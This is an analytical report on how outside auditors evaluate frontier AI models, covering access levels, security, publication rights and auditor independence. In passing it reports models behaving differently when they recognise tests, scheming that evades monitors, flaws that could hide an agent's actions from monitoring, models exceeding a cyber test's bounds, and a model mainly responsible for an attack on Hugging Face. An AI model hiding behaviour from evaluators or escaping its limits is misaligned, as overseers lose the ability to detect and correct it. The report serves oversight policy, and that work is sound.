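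Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors run the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, look for spoken and unspoken signs that the model recognizes a test, and narrow their claims accordingly. A claim that the model can do something still holds up well, since the test showed it doing so, but recognition badly weakens a claim that the model rarely does something, especially deception, which a model has the most reason to suppress while being watched. When a task exists only as a test and has no realistic counterpart, Vishwarupe and colleagues would have the auditor report that the claim about real use is undetermined.

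## What an auditor may see and publish

An auditor needs usage records to measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, and the developer holds those records. The developer also controls the unreleased models, the training data and its engineers' time. The conclusions an auditor can reach therefore depend heavily on what the developer agrees to show, and what the public learns depends on a second agreement about publication.

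### The parts of access

The European Union's Code of Practice commits developers who sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define it by dividing access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Embedded auditing has added access to staff, because an engineer can explain what is missing from a log if the auditor is free to ask.

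With black-box access, the auditor sends the model requests and reads its outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include several things at this level that ordinary customers rarely get: earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, and a way to switch off the classifiers that screen requests and answers. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, and can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data the auditor chooses. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that refusals were hiding. With white-box access, the auditor can also see all the model's internal activity and set a new objective for the extra training. The developer can provide all three levels without handing over the weights, because the auditor can work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

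Auditors benefit from information about the training data, the setup of the released product, the developer's safeguards and its own test results. Developers can disclose each in more or less detail. For test results, the minimum is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. A fuller disclosure describes the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest includes complete reports and red-teaming transcripts.

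The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, half the Code's minimum. Evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones in three weeks or less. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the auditor has tested something other than what customers receive.

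Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three Access Levels (ALs), which describe only what the evaluator receives. The AI Assurance Levels, by contrast, grade how much to trust an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the extras above | Outline of training topics, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
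| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full view of internal activity and custom training objectives | Adds breakdown of training data, full test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

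They regard AL1 as the minimum the Code allows and AL2 as "clearly within reach". As of January 2026, they had found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed frontier model, though they relied on published accounts and may have missed private arrangements. Many evaluators were getting less than AL1 requires, since one week of access is a quarter of its minimum time.

Generous access of one kind does not make up for a shortage of another kind, or of time. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by sending the model requests, even for an auditor who has the full training data. Extensive documentation is of little use to an auditor who has five days to read it and run the tests.

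### Missed dangers and false alarms

Thin access makes an auditor more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of approving a forbidden action each time it receives a certain prompt, and that its approval is a single token. An auditor who tries the prompt 1,000 times has a 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37% chance of never seeing an approval. An auditor with grey-box access can read that 0.1% directly from the model's output scores. If customers then send a million such requests, the model will approve about 1,000 of them. The calculation is harder for long answers, which a model can word in many ways, but token probabilities still reduce the number of samples an auditor needs.

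Sampling also works badly when the model hides what it can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have used white-box methods on open-weight models to uncover harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. Apollo Research also argues for deeper access because models can recognise tests.

False positives, in which the auditor overstates the danger, get less attention. An auditor who cannot repeat a test may mistake a fluke for an ability. Auditors may also mistake cheating for skill if they cannot read transcripts, which is how METR at first overestimated GPT-5.4. An auditor who tests a version without safeguards, and knows nothing about the filters on the released product, may report a dangerous ability that customers cannot use.

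Sometimes an auditor cannot tell whether its findings still apply to the released model. In April 2026, AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's finding may have been out of date by release day, or the fix may have failed, and outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the problem was solved.

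### Looking earlier than the final checkpoint

More access to the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research argued on 29 September 2026 that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It said outside testing needs embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Over the next two days it published principles stating that evaluators should assess specific claims and report on them publicly, and that they need deep, persistent access.

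The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. In Apollo's analysis, a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its actions well and its reasoning does not reveal the scheming. A model might start to scheme during training before it has learned to do both, and an auditor who examined it then could find evidence that the finished model would conceal. Apollo acknowledges that this depends on scheming being substantially easier to detect during training than at the end. If a model hides its scheming well from the moment it begins, examining it earlier does not help.

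Nobody has established that the condition holds, though Redwood Research offers some indirect support. It suggests that a coherent misaligned goal may need strong covert abilities to survive training. If so, the schemers that reach the final checkpoint are the best hidden ones, and an auditor would do better to test earlier checkpoints. But Redwood also argues that current evidence does not strongly support claims that alignment assessments are reliable. Running an unreliable test on 20 checkpoints gives the auditor more chances to detect a problem by luck, but the test may miss the same problem every time.

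The Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's argument less well than Apollo implies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a separate research model, which tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier checkpoints would also have missed. Apollo had compared Sol with pre-release checkpoints, and its assessment did not find a substantially higher risk of scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page dates that assessment to 9 July, the week of the attack. Seeing the agents at work inside OpenAI, with the impossible tasks and the shared cache, might have given evaluators warning. That is a good reason to embed evaluators, but it has little to do with access to checkpoints.

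Apollo has a stronger argument in the claims it is now assessing at OpenAI, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor with only the final checkpoint can test the claim about strong tests and part of the claim about reasoning, but would need training records to test the claim about incentives and the company's logs to test the claim about internal use.

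### The security case against wide access

Developers worry that anyone who can examine a model closely can also steal it, damage it or leak its secrets. The fullest study of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the study, which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It covers private evaluators of closed models and excludes government regulators.

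Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, so an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps appreciably, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing safeguards |
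| Model internals, read-only | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use as a weapon; access that continues after the work ends |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and surrounding software | Access that continues after the work ends |
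| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues after the work ends |

Every kind of access carries risk. Even someone who can only query a model might copy part of it by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, though Hurel and colleagues rate that threat as medium. Access that allows changes to a model's internals is the most dangerous, because a hidden change could affect every later user.

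The example closest to an audit is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other examples involve no evaluators. One is the case of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that the ratings are indicative.

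The ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not how much risk an auditor adds. Every paying customer can send queries and try to bypass safeguards, and many employees can already reach material that an auditor would see. The table is a good list of what to protect, but it would be a poor reason for refusing access. Hurel and colleagues do not use it to argue for refusal and instead want protections matched to the particular evaluation.

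Their proposed controls are mostly familiar from computer security. They recommend secure enclaves, screened personnel and logged sessions to guard against theft. A secure enclave is protected hardware where an evaluator can analyze the weights without copying them. They would also limit evaluators' access to what the task requires, issue hardware security keys, and make logins expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data, and would protect good-faith research from legal liability. The developer would be responsible for the technical controls, and would share responsibility for most of the rest with the evaluator.

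Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that developers may lack staff with the time or experience to set up these safeguards. A simpler solution is to have the auditor work on the developer's premises. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, and both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

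The RUSI study deals only with risks that people cause, but models can cause risks too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which models acted beyond the boundaries of a cyber test. An auditor who receives a model with lowered safeguards needs to be able to contain it, which is harder than keeping a document confidential.

### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilot

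In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set out terms for giving evaluators internal access. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. METR has the top tier, which gives six of its employees Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier.

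OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November. The four assessors have different tasks and, in several respects, different rules. thezvi quotes the terms at length, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) adds detail on Apollo's terms.

| | Anthropic's three tiers | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tier 1: narrow investigations, such as SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Tier 3: METR's work on risks, incidents and company practices | Apollo: subversion of the developer's control. METR: misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward). Transluce: quality of alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training |
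| Duration | No end date reported for METR | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Materials | Tier 1: limited. Tier 2: more information. Tier 3: similar to an employee's | Varies by assessor: selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
| Excluded matters | Tier 3: customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed models, periods and questions, plus what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
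| Redaction | Tiers 2 and 3: Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | Apollo: OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Tier 1: only with approval. Tiers 2 and 3: without approval | Apollo: two reports with its own conclusions. Transluce: no public results on internal-only models. Goodfire: will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

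METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these, but it still falls short of the white-box access that Brundage and co-authors require for high assurance, which includes the model's architecture. Anthropic describes its arrangements with other partners, including Accenture's AI business Faculty, as early and more limited. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it has less freedom than Apollo has at OpenAI. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the current review.

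On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. thezvi welcomed OpenAI's pilot but concluded that it did not meet that pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot use the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Transluce's planned follow-up would at least examine how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

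Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It contrasted the pilot with METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already made a public commitment.

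OpenAI says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. It also says that norms for embedded work are not yet standardised, and presents the pilot as a first phase. It cites the White House Accord, which requires outside assessment, and the pilot may well satisfy that requirement.

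Security is a reasonable justification for keeping code on the premises or withholding details that a competitor could copy. It is a much weaker justification for letting a company choose which employees Apollo interviews, because the company would most like to leave out the employee with the most awkward things to say. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but it does give outsiders training records and unreleased models, which most pre-release tests did not include. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

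### Control over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. That would have been a step back from the spring, when the pilot across four developers gave METR more editorial independence than earlier engagements had.

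By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened, at least with some evaluators. The company told Reuters that it was not seeking significant control in all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports but normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. However, a contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its tiers the next day.

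Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The remedies discussed included having employees watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Either could damage an audit, because staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator confined to one company cannot compare it with others.

Redaction is difficult because a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. A new training method, for instance, might be valuable to a competitor and also explain why a model hides its reasoning. A company could redact the method in good faith and still leave readers unable to judge the auditor's conclusion.

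*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that audit reports disclose the auditor's identity and access, the audit's scope and methods, the integrity of the process, and any review of the findings. To judge how much they can infer from a redacted report, readers also need to know what kind of material is missing, whether the auditor saw it, and whether it affected the conclusions.

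METR (2026) opened its August report on the Hugging Face attack by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who trust METR can therefore treat the visible evidence as a fair basis for those conclusions. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had access to the unredacted original, assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them, and tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its own view.

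The public learned much less from the July exercise on OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, although they expected more transparency in future. The summary shows that the monitoring had serious flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, but readers cannot tell whether these were the worst ones. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

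When an auditor can report a company's refusal to confirm information, the refusal can be evidence about that information. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. To take an invented example, suppose that before learning of a refusal, a reader thinks a piece of information is equally likely to be damaging or harmless. If the company refuses to attest to 60% of damaging information and 20% of harmless information, a refusal raises the probability that the information is damaging to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If the company refuses equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 50%. The grounds for refusal therefore matter, because a refusal is weaker evidence of damaging information when the company also withholds harmless information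 more often.

Under Transluce's terms, the public will not see its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one such model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. METR's November review of Anthropic could give conclusions about internal models, but so much of the evidence was redacted that readers learn mainly what METR believes and roughly how confident it is. They cannot check the reasoning themselves, so how much they trust its conclusions has to depend on METR's competence and independence from Anthropic.

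## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Readers who cannot check an auditor's evidence have to ask whether the auditor had a reason to go easy on the company. A fee is one such reason, but a company can also reward or punish an auditor without paying it anything. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the test that METR sets its own staff: write down every detail of a possible conflict of interest, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test is a good one, but it doesn't tell anyone what to look for. Independence is easier to judge as five separate conditions:

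- The developer owns no part of the auditor and has no say in running it.
- The auditor does not rely on the developer's money.
- The auditor has no other business with the developer, such as consulting or joint sales.
- The auditor need not fear that a harsh report will cost it access to the next model.
- Somebody other than the developer picks the auditor and its staff.

An auditor can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week assessment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Some of that control is reasonable, since OpenAI has to know who is working on its premises. Transluce has also won two useful protections.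 It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the opposite arrangement, a regulator could choose the auditor and require the developer to pay.

The AI Evaluator Forum open letter of 18 September addresses some of the five conditions. Besides limits on ownership and other business, its signatories want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, when they reach unflattering conclusions, and funded in a way that leaves them confident of surviving it. They also want each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise. But they would let a developer pay its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings, and they do not ask for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. Several signatories work for evaluators, including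 Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, though all signed in a personal capacity.

### Four auditors against the five conditions

| Auditor | Ownership | Developer's money | Other business | Can the developer withhold future access? | Who decides on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic and OpenAI | No stake reported | Refuses payment but accepts free use of models | None reported | Yes | The developer has to agree |
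| Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic | No stake reported | Anthropic pays it directly | Joint business group built around Claude | Yes | Anthropic chose it |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | OpenAI explored buying it; Anthropic has invested in it | No payment terms reported | Sells its technology to AI developers | Yes | OpenAI chose it |
| AISI | Part of the British state | None | Its government has cooperation agreements with developers | Yes | The developer has to agree |

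Among the private evaluators, METR is the most financially independent of developers. Its *Why donate?* page rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compared that with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold, but it clearly does not need a developer's fee to survive.

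Critics also question the source of the donors' money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Bak-Coleman extends the complaint to most of the leading evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react to the same arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but it is less clear which way the bias would run, because many of these charities give out of concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and a donor with that concern might welcome an alarming report.

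Staff moving between evaluators and developers is a more concrete problem. Under the Forum's disclosure standard, AEF-1, evaluators are asked whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence for this is METR's own disclosures, which went further than the standard required. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but the evaluator still has a reason to please a future employer.

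METR's greatest weakness is that it depends on developers for access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that its pilot across four developers required access to their internal models. Any of the four could refuse next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that this puts evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that might end the relationship. There is some evidence that METR resists the pressure. It published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it top-tier access by October. This one case is encouraging, but outsiders cannot tell how many criticisms an evaluator has withheld.

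Accenture's position is almost the reverse, since Anthropic pays for its work directly. On 18 September, the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic announced that Accenture's Faculty would work inside the company, testing its models and safeguards. AFP reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the same money as investment in AI safety. Under either description, the money is not Accenture's fee.

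The two companies were already partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group built around Claude, which would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture makes money by helping other companies use Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt its sales. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's limit on other business. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives the firm a stake in the success of Anthropic's main competitor.

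When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled system for funding them. It said it was funding Accenture's work itself because the work was important and urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This is a reasonable defence of the fee, but it does not explain why the first embedded evaluator had to be a firm that also sells services based on Claude.

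Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to debug training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. This looked a lot like contract work to thezvi. Goodfire may still find dangers that nobody else would, but a developer that hires a specialist to help debug its models is paying for engineering and should not count that work as an audit.

OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches. They discussed a price more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese technology news site's summary of that report, Goodfire's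 managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Goodfire turned down the acquisition but still has good reason to want OpenAI as a customer.

Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Nothing in the companies' announcements indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment is tiny next to Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation, and Goodfire's interest in selling to OpenAI seems a much more likely source of bias.

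AISI is the only one of the four that receives no support from developers or private donors. It had £66 million a year in public money and more than 100 technical staff when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026. No developer can cut that budget, but testing is voluntary, so a developer that disliked AISI's last report could withhold its next model. Public funding also exposes AISI to political pressure. It is part of a government department that signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 on using AI in public services, and ministers who want those companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a damning report about them.

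All four auditors fail the condition on future access, regardless of who funds them, because no developer has to admit any of them. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company that can choose its reviewer can favour a lenient one without asking for leniency.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

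Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two explanations may both be true. If an evaluator needs information that a policy forbids employees to share, an employee who provides it breaks the policy by helping the evaluator. The public does not know what the three researchers shared or with whom, so nobody outside can judge whether OpenAI acted fairly. Employees who believe that their colleagues lost their jobs for being candid will be more careful in later audit interviews, even if they are wrong about the reason. The signatories of the open letter asked for candid, one-on-one conversations with staff, but they sought protection from retaliation only for evaluators,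 not for the employees who talk to them.

### When the audited company pays

Under an "auditee pays" arrangement, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. This is normal in accounting, and OpenAI has offered it to AI evaluators for some time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the results. OpenAI calls the assessor the "Supplier" in the contract excerpts it published with this explanation.

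A fee that doesn't depend on the findings can still distort an audit, because the auditor also wants next year's fee. Suppose a contract earns the auditor $1 million a year in profit and would normally last ten more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points would cost the auditor an average of 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million. A soft report would cost the auditor only if the problem it hid were discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the damage to the auditor's reputation would have to exceed $4 million / 0.05 = $80 million before honesty became more profitable. These figures are invented, and many auditors care about more than profit. But there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client is serious, and the worst failures may be too rare for concern about reputation to keep auditors honest.

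The best-known example comes from financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved, and the scandal destroyed Andersen too. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose them, but the partners who handled the account could not. The people at Faculty who run the Anthropic contract will likewise care about keeping it, so Accenture's size is less of a safeguard than it may seem.

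Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and set up a public board to inspect auditors. Separate securities rules forbid an accounting firm to have a direct business relationship with a company it audits, so a firm with Accenture's ties to Anthropic almost certainly could not audit Anthropic's accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar inspection body for AI auditors, along with standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Although accounting scandals have continued since 2002, the reforms suggest that audits paid for by the audited company can work tolerably well if the other conditions of independence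 are strong, but those conditions are mostly weak in AI auditing.

Credit rating is a closer parallel. A rating agency forecasts how likely a borrower is to repay, and a judgement that an AI model is safe is also a forecast. Investors generally paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the borrowers and banks that issued the debt. By the 2000s a few large banks were issuing huge numbers of mortgage-backed securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could take its business to another. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market, and agencies paid by investors might have made the same mistake. But agencies paid by issuers had little commercial reason to look for errors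 in models that kept their clients happy.

### Other ways to pay

Under a levy, every developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and an independent body would pay the auditors. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough for the continuing AAL-3 audit that Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost several million. But a levy needs a law or an agreement that every developer keeps. If an industry association runs the fund, the developers still collectively control the auditors' income.

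A pooled fund could combine voluntary contributions from developers, insurers, large customers and governments, and could start without a law. No auditor would depend on a single contributor for its pay. But contributors could leave, most likely after a report they dislike, and someone has to decide which auditors the fund supports. Brundage and colleagues are also interested in having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That incentive applies only to losses the insurer has agreed to cover. Some insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether, and no policy could cover the worst outcomes that frontier audits are supposed to prevent.

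If a regulator assigns the auditor, a developer cannot shop for one. The best evidence for assignment comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and measured some of the emissions again to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that assignment alone would work. Auditors' work would also be harder to check in AI, because measuring smoke a second time is much easier than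 getting a second opinion on whether a model is scheming.

To assign auditors, a regulator needs enough expertise to know which auditor suits which job, and enough political support to be given that power. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

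Philanthropy pays for much of the work now. It is quick, needs no law, and has allowed METR, the best-known evaluator, to refuse all money from developers. But donors can change their minds, may have interests in the industry, and cannot make a developer give auditors access. Even METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these arrangements yet, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. That caution is sensible, though combining a compulsory levy with assignment by a public body would at least address the two conditions that auditors now fail most often, which are how they are selected and whether they fear losing access.

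### The comparison with bank examiners

Banking already has something close to that combination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American regulator, stations examiners full-time inside the largest national banks. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the law entitles them to see its books. The OCC pays them from fees it charges all the banks it supervises.

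METR's six employees at Anthropic resemble resident bank examiners in their daily work, but they are there under an agreement that Anthropic could decline to renew. However, METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

Bank examiners have missed serious problems despite their legal powers. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives trades by its London office, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had dozens of examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up when routine data did not arrive. An AI evaluator working on site at a developer could similarly miss an unreported training run.

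Fees can also weaken oversight when the firms paying them can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was also funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the thrift office after the financial crisis. AI developers could similarly switch to a more lenient overseer if several levy-funded bodies competed to oversee them.

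American law bars a senior examiner of a large bank from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for AI auditors, in both directions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods among the protocols for its pilot.

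## Which organisations are able to audit frontier models

An auditor that no developer chose or paid still has to be able to do the work. Auditing a frontier model takes six kinds of competence, and no organisation is strong in all of them.

The skill most specific to this field is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. People learn it by working with current models, and habits formed on last year's models may mislead them.

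An auditor also needs expertise in whatever danger it is assessing. Biologists have to check the questions in a test about biological weapons. A cyber specialist has to judge whether an attack on a simulated network would work on a real one. A specialist in model behaviour has to judge whether good conduct in a test is likely to continue outside it. Brundage and colleagues add expertise in governance, which is needed to examine how the company makes decisions. They suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, because one organisation will rarely employ all these people.

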